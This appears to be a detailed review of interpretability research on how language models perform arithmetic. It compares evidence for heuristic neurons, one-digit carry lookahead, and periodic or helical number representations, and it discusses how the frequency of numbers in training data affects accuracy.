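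Besides ranges, the researchers found neurons that responded to answers with a particular remainder, such as those divisible by 8, or a particular digit pattern, such as a 6 in the tens place. A few were active when the two operands were equal, and in subtraction these favoured 0. Some division neurons favoured a small set of unrelated results, such as 4, 5 and 7. Other neurons responded to only one operand. These often didn't favour plausible answers directly, but seemed to supply information that later layers used.

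An automatic procedure then matched neurons to rules. If a rule held for *k* problems, the procedure took the *k* problems on which the neuron was most active (or, for rules about answers, contributed most to the right answer) and counted how many fitted the rule. An overlap of at least 60% counted as a match, and 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. A match is stronger evidence when the rule covers few problems. Few subtractions have an answer between 150 and 180, so a neuron is unlikely to reach 60% on that rule by accident. But half of all problems have an even first operand, so a neuron only slightly more active for even numbers would pass. Nikankin and colleagues set the threshold by estimating false matches by hand, and they acknowledge that their list contains only the kinds of rule that people can recognize.

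### Switching the rules off

To test whether the rules affect the answers, the researchers first ablated, or switched off, all the neurons that matched one rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. It did not fall further partly because other rules still supported the right answer, and partly because some neurons were inactive on problems their rule should have covered.

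For each problem, they then used the operands and the correct answer to list all the rules that should apply, and switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer this way brought accuracy close to zero.

These results are hard to explain by recall. If the model looked up a stored entry for 226 − 68, general facts about the problem, such as whether the first operand is even, shouldn't predict which neurons the answer depends on. Ranking neurons by their average effect would miss a neuron that stored a single problem, because that neuron would matter in only one case out of a hundred. But the model could still answer with only the top-ranked neurons in its later layers working normally, so it didn't need such entries there. It probably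 didn't look up the pair earlier either, because each of the three main heads passed on information only about its own token, and the two operands didn't come together until about the middle of the network.

Later work found that models also use the same neurons for problems in other formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three small Llama 3 models the same calculations written as bare sums, Python code and word problems. The most important neurons for the three formats overlapped, and switching off the shared ones quickly degraded the results. A model that had memorized the text of particular sums would be unlikely to use the same neurons for a word problem with the same numbers.

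The researchers also looked at calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. Because the copied activity came from a run that reached the right answer, this shows that these neurons carry the answer, but not how the model computes it.

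Naganna and colleagues also sorted the shared neurons by type of rule. One neuron can follow several rules, so it could receive several labels. For bare additions in the 8-billion-parameter model, they assigned about 2,300 labels. Only 22 were for neurons tied to one exact result, and none were for neurons tied to one exact operand. The rules were less stable across the three formats than the neurons were. For addition, 54% of the shared neurons had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, compared with only 20% to 25% for the other operations.

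### Mistakes, and the growth of the rules

A set of heuristics could give a wrong answer because no rule covers the problem or because the rules that cover it are too weak. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which is evidence against missing rules. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower on those problems, so the researchers attribute the errors to weak support. But if these neurons produce the answer, a wrong answer almost has to come with weaker support for the right one, and the comparison doesn't explain why the support was weaker for some problems than for others.

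To see when the rules appear, the researchers examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 training steps from step 23,000, where it first did well at arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. The final rule neurons appeared gradually. At each earlier stage, the neurons that would last to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the rule neurons' total contribution. The ablation by problem also worked at every stage, so the researchers found no sign of an earlier mechanism that the rules later replaced.

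The accuracy gap that Biderman and colleagues measured in other sizes of Pythia widened over much the same period. This would happen if the models learned the rules for common numbers first, but neither group compared the two directly.

Nikankin and colleagues place their mechanism between recall and a robust algorithm, and in their conclusion they call it "a combination of many memorized rules". *Memorized* here means that the model has stored the patterns and the answers that go with them, rather than deriving them from a principle. It does not mean that the model recalls whole calculations, since it has not stored 226 − 68 = 158.

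The researchers' evidence is strongest for the two Llama models. Without solved examples, GPT-J got only 23% of additions and 9% of subtractions right, and Pythia-6.9B got 30% and 4%. Both did better at division, but half of the division problems have the answer 0. The researchers studied only correct answers, so their explanation covers a minority of these two models' additions and subtractions.

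Heuristics may also be only part of the mechanism. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* found that adding up heuristics predicted models' behaviour better than the alternatives it considered, but it acknowledges that the same model may also compute exactly. A small exploratory analysis in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that heuristic neurons may be parts of circuits for individual digits.

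### Looking one digit ahead

A model that writes an answer in several tokens has to predict carries. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models use a shortcut in which they add the operands' digits in each column and predict the carry into it from only the next column to the right.

For 147 + 293, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 4 + 9 = 13. Thirteen produces a carry whatever happens in the units, so the first digit is 4, which is correct. For 147 + 255, the tens add up to 4 + 5 = 9. That produces a carry only if the units produce one first, and the shortcut does not look at the units. It has to guess between 3 and 4. In general, if the digits in the next column add up to *t*, the guessed carry is one of

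⌊t / 10⌋ and ⌊(t + 1) / 10⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With two operands, these differ only when *t* is 9.

Baeumel and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which read and write single digits. They wrote 100 additions for each way in which a carry can or cannot reach the hundreds, and recorded how often the first digit was right:

| Situation | Example | Is one digit ahead enough? | Mistral | Gemma |
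|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | Yes | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | Yes | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 = 401 | No | 77% | 81% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | No | 71% | 86% |

The models had trouble exactly where the shortcut fails. Probe results were consistent with this. While the models were writing the first digit, a probe could identify the answer's units digit less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. It identified the tens digit notably better.

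However, the models scored between 71% and 86% on the two hard kinds of problem, where guessing would give 50%, so they must have had some information about the units. The overall prediction is also less exact than it appears, because it treats all possible sums of two digits as equally likely. Baeumel and colleagues count 19 such sums, of which one is ambiguous, and so predict (18 + ½) / 19 = 97.4% accuracy on the first digit. Without solved examples, Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. But ten of the hundred possible pairs of digits add up to 9, the ambiguous sum, so for evenly distributed digits the prediction should be 95%.

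With more operands, the carry can be larger and more sums become ambiguous. Four operands can produce a carry of up to 3, which leaves 9 of the 37 possible column sums ambiguous. The same counting method gives a predicted accuracy that falls to 87.8% for four operands and 55.5% for ten. When the prompt contained one solved example, measured accuracy on the first digit followed this decline fairly closely, but it fell below the prediction for eight or more operands. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that models see few sums this long in training.

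Llama 3 writes a three-digit answer as one token, and it got the first digit right in all the hard three-digit cases. The researchers therefore tested it on six-digit numbers, which take two tokens. In 111382 + 111634 = 223016, the carry starts in the tens, passes through the hundreds and changes the last digit of the first token from 2 to 3. Llama's accuracy on that digit dropped sharply on such problems, although it did well when the carry began in the hundreds. It handled carries within a token, but it too seemed to look only one digit ahead when a carry crossed from one token to another.

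Recall does not predict this pattern, because there is no reason why sums whose tens digits add up to 9 should be rarer in text. A loose collection of rules wouldn't quite produce it either. The errors follow the steps of column addition and appear where one step takes too few of the digits ahead into account, much as they would in an algorithm with a faulty part. The shortcut is a heuristic, as Baeumel and colleagues call it, in the sense that it can be wrong, but it works the same way for every number.

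Mistakes with borderline carries also occur in much larger models. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked leading models of 2025 to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and write just the answer. They defined a *close carry* error as carrying when a column adds up to 9, or failing to carry when it adds up to 10. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were of this kind. However, the category includes errors that the shortcut should not cause. For example, a column of 5 + 5 = 10 always produces a carry, and looking one digit ahead should be enough to detect it.

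Bie and colleagues found that these errors were largely independent of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, it should get a sum with *n* close carries right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 2%, it would get a sum with eight close carries right 85% of the time. A missing rule should cause the same failure every time, so these errors look more like cases where two answers have nearly equal support and the model sometimes produces the wrong one. That agrees with the weak support that Nikankin and colleagues found, but Bie and colleagues did not look inside the models.

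### Weights that few texts use

A different kind of evidence comes from removing parts of a model's weights without deciding in advance which rules to look for. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, did this with the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They sorted the weights by *loss curvature*, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. Near those values, a small step of size *s* in a given direction raises the loss by roughly

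½ × curvature × *s*²

so the model tolerates changes in a flat direction and suffers from changes in a sharply curved one. A direction here is a particular combination of changes to many weights at once.

A memorized passage depends on very exact weights, so some directions are sharply curved for that passage, but these directions differ from passage to passage. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest, its average curvature is only 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1. Averaging therefore separates the weights used for most texts from those used for only a few.

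Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens of training text. In the MLP layers numbered 23, 24 and 25, they took two of the three weight matrices and broke each into components. They kept the most curved components until these accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest. The edited model could complete only 3% to 16% of the passages that it had previously recited word for word. On other tasks, it kept the following share of its original performance:

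- Logical reasoning: 95% to 106%
- Questions with the source text supplied: 93% to 99%
- Factual questions from memory: 74% to 86%
- Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic: 66% to 74%

The last group includes a test of two-digit addition and subtraction. In one word problem, about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same working as the original model until the final step, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. The edited model's score on a set of harder mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions from the same collection stayed at about 26%.

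This suggests that arithmetic depends on weights that ordinary text rarely uses, as one would expect of a large collection of special-purpose rules. It doesn't show that the model had stored individual sums. Suppose the model had a general mechanism for carrying, with a curvature of 100 in the one text out of 1,000 that used it. Its average curvature would be 0.1, a tenth of that of the modest direction that every text uses, and the edit might well remove it. Merullo and colleagues say that the sums may be memorized or may need narrowly used directions for precise calculation, and that flat directions could contain sophisticated structure. The size of the losses also counts against simple storage. If the model stored sums the way it stored quotations, both should have suffered about equally, but about two thirds of its performance in mathematics survived.

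Merullo and colleagues compared results by frequency for facts, but they did not sort the arithmetic problems by how common their numbers were. The edit hardly affected some common factual relations, such as a country's largest city, while accuracy on companies and their chief executives, among the rarest relations, fell by 78%. The frequency ranking was approximate and came from an earlier OLMo model.

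### Rare numbers and other tokenizers

On the heuristics account, a rare number should be harder than a common one, but not as hard as it would be if the model relied on recall. The number 87 may be rare, but it shares its final digit with 17 and 27 and its range with 80 and 85, so rules the model learned from those numbers also apply to it. For a rare number, the neurons that implement these rules might be less active than they should be, or add less to the right answer. The gap between common and rare numbers should then be largest in multiplication, where neighbouring operands have very different products and a rule learned on one is less useful for the next. GPT-J's gaps fit this prediction, although multiplication is also harder for other reasons.

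Nobody appears to have tested this at the level of neurons. A test would be fairly simple, because Nikankin and colleagues already measured how much the rule neurons contribute to the right answer. Researchers could compare that contribution for common and rare operands in GPT-J or Pythia, whose training text is public. They would have to include problems the model gets wrong, because the ones a model like GPT-J gets right probably contain few rare numbers.

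The closest existing studies address other questions. The digit-selective neurons in *Benford's Curse* concern common digits in the output, not rare operands. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) examines neurons in the final MLP layer that specialize in rare tokens of any kind. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it varies how common the tokens are while keeping the task the same. The study extracted separate circuits for common and rare tokens in five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, but each circuit worked about as well on the other kind of token. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of their performance. If arithmetic is similar, models process rare numbers with the same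 mechanism as common ones. But the tasks were copying a sequence and making verbs agree with their subjects, and the study compared connections between whole components, so it could have missed differences between neurons within a component.

Changing the tokenizer should change the rules. In Llama 3, a neuron can favour answers from 150 to 180 because each of those numbers has its own token. In a model that writes one digit at a time, the rules would have to favour one of ten digits at each step, so a rule about the range 150 to 180 would become a rule about the tens digit. Such a model might need fewer rules and come closer to working column by column. Nikankin and colleagues studied only models with multi-digit tokens, and they say that the same analysis of a single-digit model might lead to different conclusions.

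## The case for structured computation: digit circuits and periodic number codes

Many of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 concern either the rough size of an answer or its remainder after division. According to the structured computation account, the network encodes numbers so that the same operation can add any two of them, and these rules reflect the small part of that operation that each neuron performs. The model could therefore solve sums it has never seen.

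### Numbers on circles

Imagine a clock face with ten hours instead of twelve. The number *n* sits at the angle 2π*n*/*T*, where *T* is the *period*, the number of steps in a full turn. Its position is the point

( cos(2π*n*/*T*), sin(2π*n*/*T*) ).

With *T* = 10, each step is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. Numbers ten apart share a position, so the position gives only the last digit. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 7 + 8, the sum is 252° + 288° = 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°. The number at 180° is 5, the last digit of 15. This works for every pair because 2π*a*/*T* + 2π*b*/*T* = 2π(*a* + *b*)/*T*.

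A network holds coordinates, not angles, but two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The coordinates of 7 are (−0.31, −0.95) and those of 8 are (0.31, −0.95). The first identity gives −0.10 − 0.90 = −1 and the second gives −0.29 + 0.29 = 0. The point (−1, 0) is at 180°, which is the correct angle for the sum.

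One circle gives only a remainder, so a model needs several. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of 17, which sits at 1 on the circle of period 2, at 2 on the circle of period 5, at 7 on the circle of period 10 and at 17 on the circle of period 100. The largest circle could distinguish all numbers below 100 by itself, but neighbours are only 3.6° apart, so a slightly noisy network would confuse 15 with 16. Those two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle of period 2.

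The network also has to turn positions on circles into a score for each possible answer. Suppose that the true sum is *s* and that a candidate *m* gets the score

cos(2π(*m* − *s*)/2) + cos(2π(*m* − *s*)/5) + cos(2π(*m* − *s*)/10) + cos(2π(*m* − *s*)/100).

If *s* is 15, then 15 scores 4, 16 scores only 1.1, and 25 scores 3.8. A number ten away from *s* is therefore harder to distinguish from it than a number one away. The number 115 also scores 4, so the model needs some other indication of size to rule it out. Researchers call codes of this kind *Fourier features*, after the method of writing a signal as a sum of waves.

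### Fast and slow waves in GPT-2

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for such waves in GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on addition problems such as "Put together 15 and 93", with both numbers at most 260. On the 10% of examples held out for testing, it was right 99.7% of the time.

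They then checked what the model would have answered if it had stopped after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, its answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct one. A model that retrieved a stored sum would be more likely to jump to it at a particular layer, as models do when they recall the capital of a country.

Next, the researchers took the scores that each part of the network gave to the possible answers and broke them down into waves. The strongest fast waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, favoured answers with the right remainder. Slower waves favoured all numbers of roughly the right size. For 15 + 93, the five strongest waves together were enough to pick out 108.

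The researchers filtered these waves out of the attention layers, the MLP layers or both to see whether the model depended on them. Accuracy on the test sums fell as follows.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLP layers only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

As expected, without slow waves in the MLP layers, the model's wrong answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Without fast waves in the attention layers, they were off by less than 6. A copy of the model trained only on addition reached 94.4% accuracy and lacked the fast waves, so the periodic code seems to come from general training on ordinary text.

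This is strong evidence about a model that had just been trained on addition problems similar to the test problems, but the evidence is weaker for models without such training. Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in GPT-J and in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, when the prompt included four solved examples. Of GPT-J's errors, 93% were multiples of 10, as were all the errors made by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, the researchers could not examine the internals of the two OpenAI models, and an error of exactly 10 could also come from a model that adds column by column and gets the tens digit wrong.

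### The helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models that had no extra training in arithmetic. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. With a short instruction in the prompt, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

The researchers proposed that a model's vector for a number *a* is close to

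helix(*a*) = *C* × [ *a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), … , cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100) ]

where the periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and *C* is a matrix that they fitted to the model's activity. The first entry grows steadily with the number, while the other eight go round in circles. A curve that climbs as it turns is a *helix*, like a spiral staircase.

To test the helix formula, the researchers ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34. Inserting the helix approximation instead raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while an approximation with nine powers of *a* raised it by only 3.09. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit, but it stopped working when the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting. The vectors therefore follow a regular pattern, which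 would be surprising if each number were just a label attached to a list of stored sums.

A quantity that grows steadily with the number is not precise enough on its own to explain how accurately GPT-J adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line almost perfectly to GPT-J's number vectors, but adding numbers along this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of the sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right.

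Researchers traced addition through GPT-J in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices that represent the two operands to the last token position. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and those from 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to answer 80% of the prompts correctly. When they replaced the inputs of these neurons with values from a helix-based formula, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

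The researchers suspect that the network adds using the trigonometric identities above, but they could not isolate that computation. Their evidence shows that the network takes in helices for *a* and *b* and produces a helix for *a* + *b*, but many small rules could also produce that result. The helix for the sum fit less well in Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three models at addition, and the researchers think this model probably uses a modified method. The helix was also less useful when GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, where it recovered 66% of the effect of the real vector, less than a general-purpose compression of the same size.

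GPT-J's mistakes fit the account better. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. The answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, as they would be if the model were forgetting to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the model's final scores rose and fell with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also scored highly, as 25 does in the example above.

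### Swapping single digits in Llama 3 and OLMo 2

A model could instead handle each decimal place in a separate part of the network. *Modular Arithmetic*, from the group that proposed the lookahead limit, searched for such parts in two sizes of Llama 3 and in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. These models write a three-digit answer as a single token, so their tokenization doesn't force them to treat the digits separately.

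The researchers gave each model 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions. For each decimal place, they grouped the problems by the two digits in that place. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 belong together for the units, because all three contain 7 + 1. Then they calculated a *Fisher score* for every neuron, which in its standard form is

F = (variance of the group averages) / (average variance within the groups).

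If a neuron's activation averages 2 in half of the problems and 0 in the other half, with a variance of 1 within each half, its score is 1/1 = 1. A high score for the units means the neuron's activation depends mainly on the units digits. The circuit for each place consists of all neurons whose score for that place exceeds a threshold.

The addition circuits for the three digit places had few neurons in common, but they were large. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons in an average layer belonged to one of these circuits, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5% of a layer's neurons to reproduce the model's answers.

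The researchers tested the circuits by swapping activity between two problems. The model normally answers 347 + 231 with 578. When they replaced the activity of its units circuit with the activity from 261 + 512 = 773, it answered 573, which has the hundreds and tens digits of 578 and the units digit of 773. They repeated this with 200 pairs of problems per test, with one operand in common within each pair, and counted how often the answer changed to exactly the intended number.

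| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

This is hard to reconcile with recall, because 573 is the answer to neither problem and a model that retrieved whole answers would not be expected to produce it. The intended number was also very unlikely before the swap, which raised its average probability from 0.23% to 45.79% for the hundreds digit in Llama 3 8B.

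However, the circuits separate the digits imperfectly. Even at the best of seven thresholds for each circuit, most of the rates in the table are close to or below one half. When the researchers swapped the units in Llama 3 8B, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability and the intended answer gained only 31. Another 11 points went to the number that took both its tens and its units from the other problem, and about 30 went to numbers that no combination of the two answers' digits would produce. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the original answer usually persisted after the swap, so other parts of that network must have supported it.

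All these problems also avoided carries. When no column adds up to 10 or more, each digit of the answer depends only on its own column, so independent circuits are enough. To test whether the units circuit also contains the carry, the researchers inserted the units activity from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 makes 12, into 347 + 231 in Llama 3 8B. The answer should have changed from 578 to 582 if the circuit contained the carry, and to 572 if it contained only the digit. The probability of 572 rose far more than that of 582. The same happened with the tens, where activity from 347 + 482 = 829 favoured 528 over 628. The carry is therefore probably computed elsewhere, and without it these circuits can only add each column separately.

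### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A model can add two numbers without a separate carry step if it computes the sum's approximate size and its exact last digit. *Modular Arithmetic* cites a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, that found a pathway for each. For 36 + 59, one pathway combines "about 36" with "about 60" to get a sum near 92. The other combines the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a last digit of 5. Together, these results give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

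The researchers found these pathways by training a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLP layers, then checked the results by suppressing parts of the original model. Suppressing the signal for the final 6 weakened the last-digit pathway and left the size pathway mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The last-digit pathway kept working when they suppressed the signals for rough size.

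The component for a final 6 plus a final 9 was also active in texts that contain no written sum. One was a table of astronomical measurements in which the model had to predict a time ending in 5. Another was a list of references, where the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for two final 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

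This study can be read as evidence for either heuristics or an algorithm. It describes the pathways as heuristics that work in parallel, and each component fits that definition, since neither "near 92" nor "ends in 5" determines the answer alone. But the rules are also organised into two chains with different functions. The last-digit chain works like a table of single-digit sums, and the model uses the same table wherever it has to add. Whether this amounts to an algorithm depends on how accurate the rough estimate is. If the estimate is always off by less than five, the method is correct for every pair of numbers, but larger errors would leave gaps like those in any other collection of heuristics.

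### The same parts for months and for number words

A general method of addition should also be useful for questions that don't look like sums. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 + 8 = 14 with circles that suit decimal numbers, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it also represents the months on a circle of twelve and could have moved six steps along it.

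The researchers showed this by moving activity between problems at layer 18. When they inserted the activity for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Across months, weekdays and hours, at least 40% of such transfers gave the predicted answer, and for months the rate was close to the model's normal accuracy. In the other direction, activity from the question about August made the model answer an ordinary sum with 14, or sometimes with 114, which has the same position as 14 on every circle whose period divides 100. Counting answers like 114, more than 60% of the transfers from months gave the predicted sum.

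The transfers also showed where some errors arise. The model often got long intervals wrong, such as twenty months after October. In 63% of the transfers from questions it had answered incorrectly, the correct sum was still present (for this example, 10 + 20 = 30). In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the result to a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the model's addition to 28 neurons, 0.2% of the layer 18 MLP. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%, mostly because the model got sums of two large numbers wrong.

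The study also trained probes to read the circles during ordinary sums, and used them to change the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. This worked only after the circles were made ten times larger than normal, so the rest of the network does not depend on these circles alone. The study covers one model and does not explain how the model turns 14 into February.

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* found that the neurons that mattered most for sums in digits were mostly different from those for the same sums in words. For each format, the study selected the 1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to the answers of each of thirteen models. It measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap with digits averaged 0.145 for English words, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069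 for Italian. An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of each set was shared, whereas two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005.

The overlap was small, but models with a larger overlap between digits and English also solved more of the English problems, with a correlation of 0.75. Answers to problems in words were almost always wrong when the neurons for digits contributed little, and right more often, though not reliably, when they contributed a lot. A model therefore seems to need the neurons it uses for digit arithmetic to solve a sum in words. The researchers say they cannot infer what those neurons compute. The neurons could implement heuristics, since Naganna and colleagues found that models reuse those across formats too.

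### Giving a model the helix

In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) built a helix into training rather than searching for one in a finished model. They trained small models from scratch on web text in which 2% of the tokens belonged to addition problems, with operands up to 999, each a single token. They added a loss term that was low when the model's number vectors were arranged like points on a helix. This term specified where each number should be placed but gave no information about which sums were correct.

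The extra term raised accuracy on sums that never occurred in training, averaged over the course of training, from 18% to 70% in a model with 53 million parameters and from 24% to 77% in one with 505 million. There was no gain when the researchers assigned the points on the helix to the wrong numbers. The term worked best between 5% and 40% of the way through training. Starting it at the first step made it less effective and did more damage to the model's general language ability.

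This shows that a regular code makes addition easier to learn, which helps explain why training would produce one. It does not show that ordinary models use that code to add. A separate circle for each digit helped almost as much as the helix, and with four times as much training text, all the smallest models passed 90% even without the helix.

The benefit also depended on the operation. Hong and colleagues further trained an early version of OLMo 2 7B on a mixture of three operations. The helix raised accuracy by 13 points on addition and 19 on subtraction, but lowered it by 12 on multiplication. Adding or subtracting angles gives the position of a sum or difference, but no equally simple step gives the position of a product.

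### A periodic code or just periodic rules

Someone who favours the heuristics account can accept nearly all of these findings. A neuron that responds to odd sums implements a rule, and Nikankin and colleagues' list already included remainder rules. On this view, the studies of circles and helices describe only the periodic rules in a larger set. Some neurons in Llama 3 respond when both operands are equal, or favour a few unrelated results, and neither pattern is periodic. Claude 3.5 Haiku also has components for sums that begin with certain digits, which a few waves cannot describe.

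The reply is that the periodic neurons fit together in a way we wouldn't expect from independent rules. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 28 neurons pushes the result in a fixed direction on the circle for its period. Feucht and colleagues added these pushes as vectors for 18 + 4, and the total pointed to the position of 22 on the circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 20. The groups for different periods also write in perpendicular directions, so they don't interfere with one another.

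*Modular Arithmetic* similarly suggests that heuristic neurons may be parts of digit circuits, based on the 20 neurons with the highest Fisher scores in each circuit and layer of Llama 3 8B. Many of these neurons followed rules like those on the earlier list, and the rules tended to match the decimal place of the circuit. For example, a neuron for even answers was in the units circuit, and a neuron for answers from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit. The paper calls the suggestion preliminary and does not count how many neurons fit the pattern.

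If they are right, the two accounts disagree mainly about how much of the computation the organised parts perform. In Llama 3.1 8B, 28 organised neurons perform most of one MLP layer's computation when the model adds numbers up to 100. None of these studies shows the same for a whole model, or for multiplication, where GPT-J's accuracy depended most on how common the numbers were.

### What structured computation predicts

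If models add numbers by representing them as angles and adding the angles, the addition is no harder for 87 than for 23. How often a number appears in the training data should then affect the steps before or after the addition, but not the addition itself.

Training-data frequency could affect arithmetic before the model adds, because the model has had less training on rare numbers and may represent them inaccurately. On the circle of period 10, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so an error of more than 18° in the angle of the sum puts it closer to a wrong digit. Errors in the two operands can add up, which should make sums of two rare numbers especially unreliable.

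Frequency could matter afterwards if the model favours common answers when several have similar scores. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's scores generally declined as candidate answers got larger. They think this explains why answers 10 too low are more common than answers 10 too high. Small numbers are also more common in text, but the researchers did not examine frequency.

Their method could test this directly by fitting a helix to common numbers only, calculating where a rare number should be on it, and replacing the model's own vector for that number with the result. If the model then did as well on the rare number as on common ones, the problem would have been where the model placed that number. If it did no better, frequency would have to affect a later stage, and a failure in the addition itself would count against this account.

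Like the heuristics account, this one predicts a larger gap between common and rare numbers in multiplication than in addition. Here the reason is that adding angles doesn't produce a product, so the model must use another method. GPT-J's gaps therefore don't help decide between the two accounts.

A model can place a number on a set of circles most easily if a single vector represents the whole number, as it does with a three-digit token. If the tokenizer keeps 710 whole but splits 711, the model has to combine the pieces of 711 before it can add, and should do worse on it even if both numbers are equally common. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect models with single-digit tokens to need additional steps for the same reason, although such models also have less to compute in each pass. In Gemma 2, which tokenizes numbers digit by digit, *Modular Arithmetic* found one dominant circuit, for the digit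 the model was about to write.

Three-digit tokens also have a drawback, because they don't show the model which digits a number contains. In a simpler version of their experiment, with two-digit operands, Hong and colleagues found that switching to single-digit tokens sped up learning about as much as the best helix did, and that adding the helix to single-digit tokens helped little.

Splitting numbers into tokens from the left can misalign the tokens in a long sum. If parts of the model always combine tokens in the same way, this misalignment should cause consistent errors, concentrated at particular positions in the answer.

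## Whether the frequency correlation shows recall

GPT-J multiplies more accurately when the numbers are common in its training text. The argument for recall is that an algorithm would work equally well for common and rare numbers, so GPT-J must be recalling its answers.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because a model without an algorithm could still rely on heuristics. Razeghi and colleagues don't draw it. They write that they may not have ruled out other causes of the correlation, and they recommend experiments that change the training data. They also think that a model with no gap between common and rare numbers might still not be reasoning.

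### Small, round and common numbers

Common numbers tend to be small or round, and such numbers are also easier to multiply. Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira, in *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, published counts that help to gauge this problem. In December 2004, they used a search engine to find out how many web pages contained each whole number up to 100,000. For numbers that do not end in 0, the number of pages *N* fell with the size of the number *n* roughly as

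*N* ∝ *n*^(−1.3)

so a number eight times as large appears on about one fifteenth as many pages. Powers of ten are far more common than this trend would suggest. The number 1000 was on 154 million pages, while 777, which is smaller and unusually popular, was on 13.6 million.

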